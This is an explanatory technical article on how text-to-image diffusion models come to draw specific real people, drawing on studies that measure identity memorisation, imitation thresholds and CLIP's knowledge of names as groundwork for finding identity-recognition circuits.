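# Finding the circuits that recognise specific people in text-to-image diffusion models

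## What does it mean for an image generator to recognise a person?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, and many of the captions name people, so the models learn some people's faces. A prompt with the name "Jodie Foster" produces pictures of a woman who looks like the American actress. When two letters are changed to make "Jolie Fuster", the same model produces an equally convincing picture of a woman who is nobody in particular.

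The pair comes from *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), which defines a term for each outcome. Identity memorisation is the ability, learned in training, to draw a specific real person's likeness. Identity fabrication is drawing a plausible face for an unfamiliar name, using cues such as the gender or origin the name suggests. "Jolie Fuster" is a perturbed name, an invented one spelled much like the real one. The two spellings are so close that spelling alone poorly explains the difference between the pictures. The network must have learned something about the real name that it did not learn about the invented one.

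Alper and colleagues detect the difference from the finished images, without examining the model's internals. They close by proposing "finding interpretable circuits which encode identity recognition" as a next step. A circuit is a small set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a circuit for identity recognition yet.

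### From a name to a picture

Most open image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for examining these models, describes them as a stack of a text encoder, a denoiser that runs many times, a decoder, and a guidance mechanism.

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words). A common name may be a single token, while a rare surname often breaks into several. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, this gives 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, with padding to fill the unused places. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector at "Foster" can also depend on "Jodie". The model needs this to tell the actress Jodie Foster from the architect Norman Foster.

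The picture starts as random noise. A number called the seed determines that noise, so a researcher can run the model twice with the same seed and settings, change only the name in the prompt, and compare the results. Most current models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, while the picture itself has 786,432 colour values.

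The denoiser is the network that draws the image. In training, developers add a known amount of noise to real images, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise from the corrupted latent, the caption and the noise level. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that generation runs this process backwards. The denoiser predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and these steps repeat until a clean latent is left for the decoder to turn into pixels. Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3, use a variant called rectified flow, in which the network predicts the direction of a straight path between noise and image, but the loop is much the same.

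The name enters this loop through attention. In the classic design the operation is cross-attention, by which each part of the image reads information from the prompt's tokens:

$$
\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=XW_Q,\quad K=CW_K,\quad V=CW_V
$$

Here $X$ holds the image activations (the numbers a layer has computed so far), one row per image position, and $C$ holds the text vectors, one row per token. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every image position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors (the rows of $V$). A patch where a face is forming can thus put a large weight on the token "Foster" and take in the information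 in its value vector.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt reaches the denoiser only through cross-attention. SDXL, its larger successor, also uses a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, which enters together with the step number. Anyone who cuts the cross-attention in SDXL and still sees a trace of the person would have to check whether it came through that vector before drawing conclusions.

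Guidance comes last. At each step the program usually runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$
\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]
$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's noise prediction. With $w=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Users normally set $w$ higher, which pushes the picture further towards whatever the prompt adds. A faint likeness at low guidance may become a clear one at high guidance, so a claim that a model can draw someone applies only at particular settings.

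### U-Nets, transformers and the models now in use

The denoising network is either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer (DiT). A U-Net is a convolutional network. Its down blocks shrink the latent to a coarse grid, its middle blocks process it at that size, and its up blocks enlarge it again. Shortcuts connect down and up blocks of matching size, and cross-attention layers sit at several sizes. A DiT cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through a long stack of similar blocks at one resolution.

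Many diffusion transformers also drop the separate cross-attention step. They keep a text stream and an image stream, each with its own queries, keys and values, and run a single attention operation over both. This matters more for a circuit search than the change of shape. In a U-Net with cross-attention, every layer uses the same text vectors from the encoder. With joint attention, the text vectors change from block to block and can take in information from the partly formed image. Part of turning a name into a face could therefore happen in the text stream inside the denoiser, where researchers studying U-Nets would have had no reason to look.

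The text encoders have changed too. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes the first generation of Stable Diffusion as a U-Net with a frozen CLIP encoder, developed on subsets of the LAION-2B image collection. CLIP is a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions. "Frozen" means that the developers did not update the encoder's weights while training the denoiser, so anything the encoder holds about a name comes from CLIP's earlier training. SDXL kept CLIP encoders and enlarged the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replaced the U-Net with a transformer and added T5, a language model trained only on text.

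By late 2026, the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly get their text vectors from general-purpose language models. FLUX.2's main models have 32 billion parameters and use Mistral Small as the encoder, according to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a much smaller successor, whose image generator has 5.6 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Qwen-Image 2.1 and 12.9 billion for Krea 2. NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) identifies the new model's encoder as Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images, and describes joint attention between the text and image streams. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes a diffusion transformer that also uses Qwen3-VL and combines features from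 several of the encoder's layers, so there is no single output layer at which to inspect a name.

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1 openly in September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Its predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0, joined a Qwen3-VL encoder to a multimodal diffusion transformer (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

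An encoder of this kind has probably learned a good deal about a famous actress from text alone. The encoder and denoiser may therefore divide the work differently than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, so a circuit found in either of those models would only be a hypothesis about FLUX 3. Some image generators don't use diffusion at all. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model from November that generates images token by token, much as a language model generates text, without the kind of denoising loop described here.

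### Likenesses, copies and training photos

To decide whether a generated face is Jodie Foster's, researchers use a similarity measure from face recognition. A network such as ArcFace turns a photo of a face into a vector, called a face embedding. It is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and tends to be near 0 for unrelated faces. Alper and colleagues compare each of several generated faces with a real photo of the person and call the average cosine similarity "reference similarity".

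In their example, two versions of SDXL reached reference similarities above 0.37 for the name of Casey Wilson, an American actress, while two versions of FLUX.1 stayed below 0.07 and produced generic faces. Pose, lighting and age all change a face embedding, so even real photos of one person can score well below 1, and 0.37 is not necessarily too low for a match. The embeddings also have documented gender and racial biases, which carry over to any measure built on them.

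People use the word "memorised" in at least three senses. Image memorisation means that a model can reproduce a particular training image exactly or almost exactly. Identity memorisation means that it has learned a person's likeness well enough to put that person into new scenes. The word may also mean only that photos of the person were in the training data, which doesn't show what the model can draw.

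A model can copy a training image without learning what anyone looks like. The image may show only an object, such as a sofa, but the same is true of portraits. Suppose a publicity portrait of an obscure lecturer appears hundreds of times in the training data under one caption. A model might return that portrait whenever it gets the caption, yet be unable to generate the lecturer in profile. Such repetition makes copying more likely, and some developers now filter it out. Lee lists duplicated samples and over-represented concepts among the things Krea removes before training.

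A model can also draw a recognisable Foster on a bicycle or in a spacesuit without matching any photo it learned from. Reference similarity would measure the likeness in those pictures without searching the training set for a match. Alper and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and earlier studies of copied images, which did not address whether a model had learned a whole identity.

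Having a person's photo in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can copy the photo or draw a likeness. Everyone in the NAMESAKES dataset has a freely licensed photo on Wikipedia, the sort of image that web-scale collections tend to include. Yet for the least famous tenth, the probe could barely tell the real names from invented ones. The developers have not fully disclosed their training data, so the presence of any one photo is likely but not certain. Captions matter too, because a model can link a name to a face only if the two occur together. FLUX.1 is known for drawing celebrities poorly, and Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that its makers rewrote the captions or removed personal names from them. If so, the training set could include many photos of Casey Wilson with captions like "a smiling woman with brown hair" that don't name her.

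An image generator can even learn a person's likeness without photos. Napoleon died in 1821, before anyone had photographed a person, but image generators can draw him recognisably because they learned his likeness from paintings. The only implication that holds is the trivial one that a model can copy a training image only if that image was in the training data.

### What counts as recognition

We say that an image generator "recognises" Jodie Foster when, given her name, it draws her face across different seeds and scenes, whereas a similar invented name gets no such consistent and correct face. Ordinary face recognition goes from photo to name, as when a passport gate takes a picture and checks whose it is. An image generator goes from name to face, and no part of the pipeline above compares a face with a gallery of known people.

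This rules out some likenesses that look like recognition. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference images, and a face copied from a user's photo is not evidence that the model learned that face in training. Prompt expansion is a subtler problem. Krea 2 comes with a system that rewrites short prompts into more detailed ones, and Black Forest Labs offers something similar through its online service. If the rewriting adds someone's hair colour and jaw shape, the picture may look more like the real person because of the description. A clean test would use the name alone, with no reference image or rewriting.

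The shorthand is also ambiguous about what happens inside the model. Recognition could involve a signal that a name is familiar, shared by all the people the model can draw, followed by the retrieval of a particular face. Or there may be no familiarity signal, and "Jodie Foster" would just lead to one region of the model's activations and "Jolie Fuster" to another. Fabrication would then be whatever the network draws for a name with no face of its own. A model could also register a name as familiar without retrieving the face. For example, FLUX.1 might respond internally to "Casey Wilson" as a known name and still draw a generic woman, and a low reference similarity would not rule this out. Finding out which account is right, if either is, requires examining the model's internals.

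Researchers have a small set of tools for looking there, most of them developed on language models. They often work with features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for something recognisable, such as spectacles or, possibly, Jodie Foster. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether the name in the prompt is real or invented. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Lin and colleagues also complain that every probe needs its own labelled data and training run.

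Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. Ablation switches a component off to show what the model loses. For example, the picture might still show a woman of about Foster's age but no longer look like Foster. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher could run "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster" from the same seed, copy a single layer's activation from the Foster run into the Fuster run, and check whose face appears. If it is Foster's, that activation was enough, in that setting, to produce her likeness.

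Neither method identifies a circuit. Lin and colleagues note that tracing causes one component at a time does not by itself show how the components connect, and in early 2025 they called extracting task-specific circuits an open problem for models that combine text and images. Diffusion also makes the search larger because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, a researcher can intervene at any timestep as well as in any component. The base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 50 steps, and a layer that matters for the face at step 5 may not matter at step 45. With two guidance passes per step, each layer runs 100 times per image.

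## How can one tell from the images whether a model knows a face?

A researcher who wants to find where an image generator stores Jodie Foster's face must first check that the model can draw it. If she copies an activation from a Foster run into a Fuster run and the picture does not change, the layer may play no part in the likeness, or the model may never have learned Foster's face. She needs an outside measure of likeness to rule out the second possibility, and she can use the same measure later to test whether an intervention has changed whose face appears. She has to check each model separately, since SDXL can draw Casey Wilson and FLUX.1 cannot. Fame would be easier to use, but it is only a rough substitute. Alper and colleagues found correlations between fame and reference similarity of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model, so fame accounts for only 13 to 28 per cent of the variation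 in likeness.

Reference similarity is easy to measure if a real photo of the person is available. But an auditor with thousands of names will not have a photo for each, and someone who wonders whether a model can draw her may not want to upload one. Earlier tests for identity leakage, on both CLIP and image generators, needed real photos, the training data or access to the model's internals. Alper and colleagues tried to test for it using only the generated faces, and used real photos only to check the results.

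### Famous names and near misses

The names in NAMESAKES come from 189,697 English Wikipedia articles about people. Page views across these articles follow a roughly log-normal distribution, so a random sample would contain very few famous people. Alper and colleagues therefore divided the logarithm of the view count into bins and sampled evenly across them, then kept only people whose article had a freely licensed photo with a detectable face. The resulting 1,269 people include Shakira, with about 100,000 views in the January 2026 count, and the businessman Remo Ruffini, with about 10.

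A perturbed name replaces each part of the real name with the most similar name part on Wikipedia that starts with the same letter. Similarity is measured by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single letters one must insert, delete or change to turn one word into the other. Katie Holmes becomes Kathie Holes, and Diana Ross becomes Dyana Rossi. No perturbed name matches anyone in the Wikipedia pool, though some may well belong to real people outside it.

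The four models are SDXL-Base, FLUX.1-dev and two related distilled models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. Distillation is further training that teaches a model to finish a picture in far fewer denoising steps. SDXL-Base and FLUX.1-dev ran for 20 steps, SDXL-Turbo for four and FLUX.1-schnell for one. Every prompt was "a picture of the person" followed by the name, and each model generated four images per name from fixed seeds.

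### Measuring likeness with and without a photo

Write $e_1,\dots,e_k$ for the ArcFace embeddings of the $k$ generated faces, each scaled to length 1, and $\bar e$ for their average. If $e_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the embedding of the real photo, reference similarity is

$$
s_{\mathrm{gt}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\cdot e_{\mathrm{gt}}=\bar e\cdot e_{\mathrm{gt}}.
$$

Dispersion needs no photo. It is the average squared distance of the generated faces from their own mean:

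$$
\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2 .
$$

A model that has learned a face should draw it from every seed, which keeps the embeddings close together and $\delta$ low. If the model has not learned the name, the face depends more on the seed.

With four images the formula becomes very simple. Because every embedding has length 1, $\delta=1-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2$. If $c$ is the mean cosine similarity over the six pairs of faces, then $\lVert\bar e\rVert^2=(4+12c)/16$, and so

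$$
\delta=\tfrac{3}{4}(1-c).
$$

Four faces with a mean similarity of 0.6 have a dispersion of 0.30, and four with a mean similarity of 0.2 have a dispersion of 0.60. With two images per name, the factor would be 1/2 instead of 3/4, so dispersions from different numbers of images are not comparable.

Dispersion also limits reference similarity, which cannot exceed the length of the average $\bar e$. That length is $\sqrt{1-\delta}$, or about 0.63 when $\delta=0.60$, so high dispersion rules out a very strong likeness. Pictures with low dispersion may still be a poor likeness, since all four may show the same wrong person.

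Centroid similarity compares names with one another. Scale a name's average embedding to length 1, call the result its centroid $\hat e$, and find the most similar centroid among the other names in the dataset, $\hat{\mathcal N}$:

$$
s_{\mathrm{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'\in\hat{\mathcal N}}\hat e\cdot\hat e' .
$$

If a model uses a few generic faces for unfamiliar names, those names will have near neighbours and high values. Idris Elba's face should appear only under his own name, so his value should be low. Alper and colleagues also made the generic faces visible by blending several pictures of one unfamiliar name, such as "Gertrude Schwartz", into a single portrait. The portrait still shows the gender, age and origin that the model associates with the name.

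Because the perturbed names are spelled so much like the real ones, some of the likeness could leak into the control. "Dyana Rossi", for example, might pull the model partway towards Diana Ross. Alper and colleagues compared the perturbed names with 100 names made by shuffling real first names and surnames, using SDXL-Base. The differences were small and pointed in opposite directions. Dispersion averaged 0.58 for the perturbed names and 0.55 for the shuffled ones, whereas a leak would make it lower for the perturbed names. Centroid similarity was 0.54 for the perturbed names and 0.56 for the shuffled ones, which does point towards a leak.

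### How well the scores work

For each model, Alper and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts reference similarity from dispersion and centroid similarity, and tested it on held-out names. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in reference similarity that the regression explains. They also trained a classifier on the same two scores to tell real names from perturbed ones. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random real name above a random perturbed one, so 0.5 is chance level.

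| Model | $R^2$, dispersion only | $R^2$, centroid similarity only | $R^2$, both | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

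The classifier's labels are "real" and "invented", but a model that never learned Remo Ruffini's face should treat his name like an invented one. An AUC of 1 over all names would therefore be a bad sign. As expected, the AUC is between 0.41 and 0.56 for the least famous tenth of the dataset. On SDXL-Base, the classifier gets 90 per cent of names right among the more famous half, where most of the learned faces should be.

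Noise also limits how high $R^2$ can go, because reference similarity is measured from only four pictures and one photo. With two pictures per name instead of four, $R^2$ on SDXL-Base drops from 0.58 to 0.49. The wording of the prompt matters as well. On SDXL-Turbo, "portrait of the person" works about as well as the original prompt, but with a bare "the person" $R^2$ falls from 0.44 to 0.35. Alper and colleagues drop any name for which one of the images lacks a detectable face, and with "the person" this removes 13 per cent of the names.

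Dispersion provides most of the evidence about whether SDXL-Base knows a face, but much less for the other models. For the distilled ones, this is probably because they draw similar pictures whatever the seed, so four faces resemble each other even when the model doesn't know the name. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, measured this loss of variety in SDXL. They generated 100 images per prompt and averaged a perceptual distance called DreamSim over all pairs. For the prompt "Person", the average was 0.484 in the base model and 0.347 after distillation. A distilled model settles most of the picture's structure in its first step, whereas the base model takes about 30 per cent of its steps to do so. When they ran the first step with the base model and the rest with the distilled model, the distance rose to 0.461. DreamSim compares whole pictures,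 including pose and setting, so this result makes the explanation plausible for faces but doesn't test it directly.

The dispersion signal is also weak in FLUX.1-dev, which isn't one of the fast models. Alper and colleagues point to tuning for attractive pictures, which can narrow the range of faces a model draws. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image generator, gives an example of this from the rival Seedream models, which produce glamorous, made-up faces for the prompt "A sixty-year-old Chinese woman". FLUX.1 also draws few celebrities well, so there is less variation in reference similarity to explain.

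More surprisingly, the classifier separates real famous names from perturbed ones better for FLUX.1-dev (0.89) than for SDXL-Turbo (0.84), even though the SDXL models draw better likenesses. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev responds to a famous name with a more consistent but still wrong face, which would fit the idea of familiarity without retrieval. The classifier may instead be detecting a change in the gender or origin the name suggests, since changing the spelling can alter either. Alper and colleagues did not control for this.

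### Whose faces the measure gets wrong

All of these numbers depend on how well ArcFace similarity matches human judgments of who looks like whom. Alper and colleagues showed crowdworkers a real photo and an SDXL-Base picture for each of 100 celebrities and collected nine ratings per pair, from 1 for a different person to 5 for the same person. The ratings correlated with reference similarity at 0.56 overall. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino ones, 0.44 for Black ones and 0.36 for Asian ones. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. Each group contains few faces, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern fits the known biases of face embeddings.

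The dataset is also uneven, with 938 White people and 757 men among the 1,269. On SDXL-Base, $R^2$ is 0.60 for White people and 0.39 for Black people. On FLUX.1-dev, it is 0.44 for men and 0.15 for women. However, the classifier's AUC on SDXL-Base is highest for Black people's names, at 0.96, compared with 0.86 for White people's and 0.77 for Asian people's.

Alper and colleagues offer noise in the target as one possible explanation, but leave the question open. If ArcFace judges the resemblance to a real photo less accurately for some groups, the error directly affects the regression but not the classifier, which never uses the photo. For a circuit search, a list of "known" people chosen by reference similarity will contain more mistakes for some groups than for others. Looking at the images before choosing test cases would catch some of these mistakes.

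### How many photos a model needs

Models probably depict famous people better because the training data contains more photos of them. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images of a person, or of a painter's style, from which a model can produce a recognisable imitation. The estimates cover Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, whose LAION training collections are open to researchers.

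The direct experiment would be to train one model after another with different numbers of photos of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 photos, so they compared different people within a single trained model. They used 400 celebrities and 400 politicians whose numbers of training images varied widely.

To count those images, the researchers use a search tool to find captions that contain the name, and download up to 100,000 of the matching images. They use a face recognition network to compare each image with up to ten checked photos of the person, and discard the images that do not match. On average, only 60 per cent of the images with the right name in the caption showed the person. About a quarter of the links no longer worked.

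For each person, they generated 1,000 pictures, using five prompts with 200 seeds each, and averaged the pictures' similarity to that person's training images. They then sorted the people by image count and ran PELT, a change-detection algorithm, on the sequence of scores to find where the mean shifts. PELT cuts the sequence into segments so that the scores in each stay close to that segment's mean, and it penalises each cut so that random variation does not count as a shift. The threshold is the image count at the first cut.

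This gave thresholds of 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, and 527 and 369 in version 2.1. The main estimate was 200 to 600 images, although the algorithm found a threshold of only 112 for one set of painters.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- People are interchangeable, so a celebrity with 300 photos shows what would have happened to another celebrity with 300.
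- Nothing else affects both the number of photos and the likeness.
- Every photo of a person contributes equally to what the model learns.

To check the first, Verma and colleagues compared people whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found an average difference in score of 0.0007 for celebrities. This is weaker support than it looks, because the average could be near zero even if individual pairs differed a lot. Some of the averages for painters are negative, so positive and negative differences evidently cancel.

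Some of the exceptions the researchers found suggest that training images don't all contribute equally. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her poorly. Politicians have about twice as many solo photos as celebrities with similar counts, which may be why their threshold is lower. Other exceptions come from undercounting. The model seemed to have learned to draw a clear likeness of Thandiwe Newton from just 172 images, but the researchers found 12,177 more when they also searched for "Thandie Newton".

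*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, revised the range to between 200 and 700 images and added a fourth, older model. The estimates for faces now range from 284 to 626. The study measured the uncertainty of each estimate by repeating the procedure on 1,000 random subsets of people. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold was 399, give or take 85. Human raters who judged pictures of 40 celebrities agreed with the threshold-based classification 82.5 per cent of the time.

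In a more direct test, also in that version, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on subjects it had never seen and found that it needed about 250 images of each. They compare this with an estimate of 234 for the same model without fine-tuning, which is the figure the 2024 version gave for politicians.

A training experiment in *Boogu-Image-0.1* produced a much larger number, but it counts exposures, including repeats of the same photo. The team took 170 photos of one of its authors, gave each two Chinese and two English captions, and mixed many repeats into a training set of 12.6 million images. With a Chinese prompt, recognisable features appeared after about 5,000 exposures and a fully recognisable face after 8,000 to 9,000. Only half of those exposures had Chinese captions, so the team estimates that a model needs about 4,500 exposures with captions in the language of the prompt.

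An exposure is one showing of a photo during training, and by the end each photo had been shown about fifty times. Verma and colleagues count the images in the collection, not how often training repeats them, so the two estimates don't conflict. But 170 photos is below every threshold they found for faces. They suggest that a model cannot reproduce a person with fewer images than the threshold, and the Boogu result is a reason to doubt that when the photos repeat often enough. It is a single case that the team judged by eye, and the test prompt also mentioned the man's black hair and silver-framed glasses, which would help any model draw someone like him.

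### Ignorance, suppression and location

FLUX.1 may draw generic faces for Casey Wilson because it never learned her face. It may also have learned her face, but later tuning or a deliberate attempt to remove her keeps it out of the images. Dispersion and centroid similarity are no better than reference similarity at distinguishing these two cases.

Distillation can change a model's output while leaving much of what it has learned in place. Gandikota and Bau trained small sets of add-on weights on the base version of SDXL, some to control attributes such as age or smiling and others to add a particular subject. These add-ons also worked in the distilled versions without retraining. The distilled models produced less varied images, but they had evidently kept much of the base model's way of representing those attributes. A model that has been made to stop drawing a face might likewise still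 represent it, though this experiment did not test that.

A consistent face can also be misleading when people share a name. "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a basketball player and a machine learning researcher. If a model always drew the athlete, its images would have low dispersion but would match the researcher's photo poorly. Alper and colleagues do not account for shared names, or for people whose appearance has changed greatly over the years.

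The pictures also cannot show where the likeness comes from. The text encoder might turn "Jodie Foster" into vectors that already contain most of what is distinctive about her face, which the denoiser then draws. Or the vectors might do little more than identify her, with the face itself stored in the denoiser's weights. Both arrangements could produce the same four pictures, so the first step in telling them apart is to examine the text encoder's output.

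## What does the text encoder know about a name?

The text encoder's vectors may only identify Jodie Foster, as a library call number identifies a book without describing its contents. Whether they can also describe her face depends on whether the encoder learned from pictures or only from text.

### Encoders trained with and without pictures

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on about 400 million captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the same batch. Suppose a batch contains photos of Jodie Foster and Meryl Streep at the Oscars, with captions that differ only in the name. CLIP can match both pairs correctly only if the name makes each caption's vector reflect something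 visible in the right photo. Over many batches, training therefore pushes the text encoder to place "Jodie Foster" close to pictures of her.

This training compares the image with only one vector per caption, the one at the end-of-text marker, but Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions. The vectors at the name's positions probably hold much of the same information, because the encoder builds the end-of-text vector by attention over those positions. A good match between caption and photo doesn't prove that they do.

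Google's T5 learned from text alone. *oboro* (2025), a report on an image generator trained with limited data, describes it as a model that converts one text into another for every language task. T5 could learn that Foster is an American actress, which films she made, and that people describe her as blonde. It could hardly learn the exact distance between her eyes, because people rarely write that down. If T5 is a generator's only text encoder, the denoiser must learn which face goes with her name during its own training. T5 only has to give her name a vector that differs reliably from other people's.

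FLUX.1 comes close to this case. *AsemConsist* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on keeping a character consistent across pictures, notes that FLUX uses a single text encoder apart from one that supplies a summary vector. These are T5 and CLIP respectively, so whatever CLIP has learned about Casey Wilson's face can reach the denoiser only through that vector. This may partly explain why FLUX.1 draws celebrities poorly. Some users suspect that caption rewriting also contributes. The contrast is less sharp for the newest generators, because an encoder such as Qwen3-VL has learned from images as well as text.

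*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) shows how a text encoder's representation develops by generating images from its intermediate layers. The method takes the vectors from one layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes them to the denoiser. The paper compares Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd, which has T5. Well-known animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while obscure ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. With T5, the images first showed some kind of animal, then a mammal, and finally the right species, whereas with CLIP the first meaningful image already looked much like the final one.

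For "A photo of Steve Jobs", facial details appeared only in the images generated from the text encoder's later layers. The encoder evidently does some processing to get from the words to a particular person. But the denoiser generates all of these images, so the face could still come from the denoiser's weights. The denoiser was also trained to use only the encoder's final output, so an earlier layer may hold information about Jobs in a form that the denoiser cannot use.

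### Matching names to photos

CLIP allows a more direct test, because it places names and photos in the same space. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) used this to test whether a model had been trained on someone's photos. They gave CLIP up to 30 photos of a person and 1,000 possible names, each placed in 21 templates such as "a photo of [name]". For each template, CLIP matched every photo to the closest name, and the most frequent match became the prediction. They counted the person as part of the training data if the prediction was correct for at least one template.

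On three models trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M, the test identified more than 69 per cent of the people who were in the data, although each appeared fewer than 300 times. It produced no false positives, but only eight of the 152 people were absent from the data. With only eight, even a test that wrongly flagged 30 per cent of absent people would produce no false positives about one time in seventeen.

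Hintersdorf and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of 2.8 million images whose captions use words like "actor" in place of people's names. They added captioned photos of 100 celebrities, kept another 100 out, and trained 18 CLIP models with different numbers of photos per person. They then tested whether they could tell which celebrities were in the training data. With 75 photos each, the test found over 95 per cent of the included celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the others. With ten photos each, it found about two in three, and with a single photo it found a quarter in one of the models.

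These numbers are far below the 200 or more images that Verma and colleagues estimated a generator needs to draw someone. Choosing the right name from a list is much easier than drawing a face, and the two studies used different models. Still, CLIP may connect a name with a face that the denoiser cannot draw, which would be one way for a generator to represent a name as familiar but draw the wrong face.

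Apart from the right answer, the list of names consisted of random combinations of common American first names and surnames, so CLIP might pick "Jodie Foster" for a glamorous portrait because hers is the only celebrity's name on offer. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) largely removed this objection by using a list of 500 celebrities. CLIP put the right name first for 88.7 per cent of the photos, against 0.2 per cent by chance. Accuracy depended heavily on a person's presence on the web, roughly measured by their number of photos in a second dataset. In that dataset, it rose from 16 per cent for people with one photo to 87 per cent for those with more than 50.

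Rubab and colleagues also asked whether a face recognition network's embedding could stand in for CLIP's own image vector. If $a$ is the face embedding of a photo and $c$ is CLIP's vector for the same photo, they look for the matrix $W$ that makes

$$
\tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W+\mu_c
$$

as close to $c$ as possible over the training photos, where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average vectors. They fitted $W$ on photos of 350 celebrities and then named 150 others by comparing $\tilde c$ with CLIP's vectors for the 500 names.

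Embeddings from ArcFace and a similar convolutional network gave the right name for 16.7 and 17.0 per cent of the photos. Two transformer face recognition networks reached 61 and 63 per cent. A random matrix of the same shape performed at chance.

These 150 people were not among the 350 used to learn the matrix. If CLIP gave each celebrity an arbitrary code unrelated to appearance, a matrix learned from the first 350 would not work on the rest. Gender, age and ethnicity must explain some of the success, but probably not most of it, because even if they narrowed the 500 names to 20, a guess among those 20 would be right only 5 per cent of the time. CLIP's name vectors therefore seem to reflect what people look like in some detail. T5 had no photos to learn from, so we can't conclude anything about it from this result.

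### From person neurons to a space of names

An early study of CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), describes single neurons that respond to one public figure or fictional character in photos, drawings and images of the written name. The best-known responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90 per cent of those that activated the neuron most strongly were related to Trump. It also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence.

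These neurons belong to CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use when it generates an image from a prompt. CLIP represented most of the people it recognised with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photo came from San Francisco. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that CLIP represented the city as a direction across many neurons. A search for the representation of Jodie Foster should therefore start with such directions.

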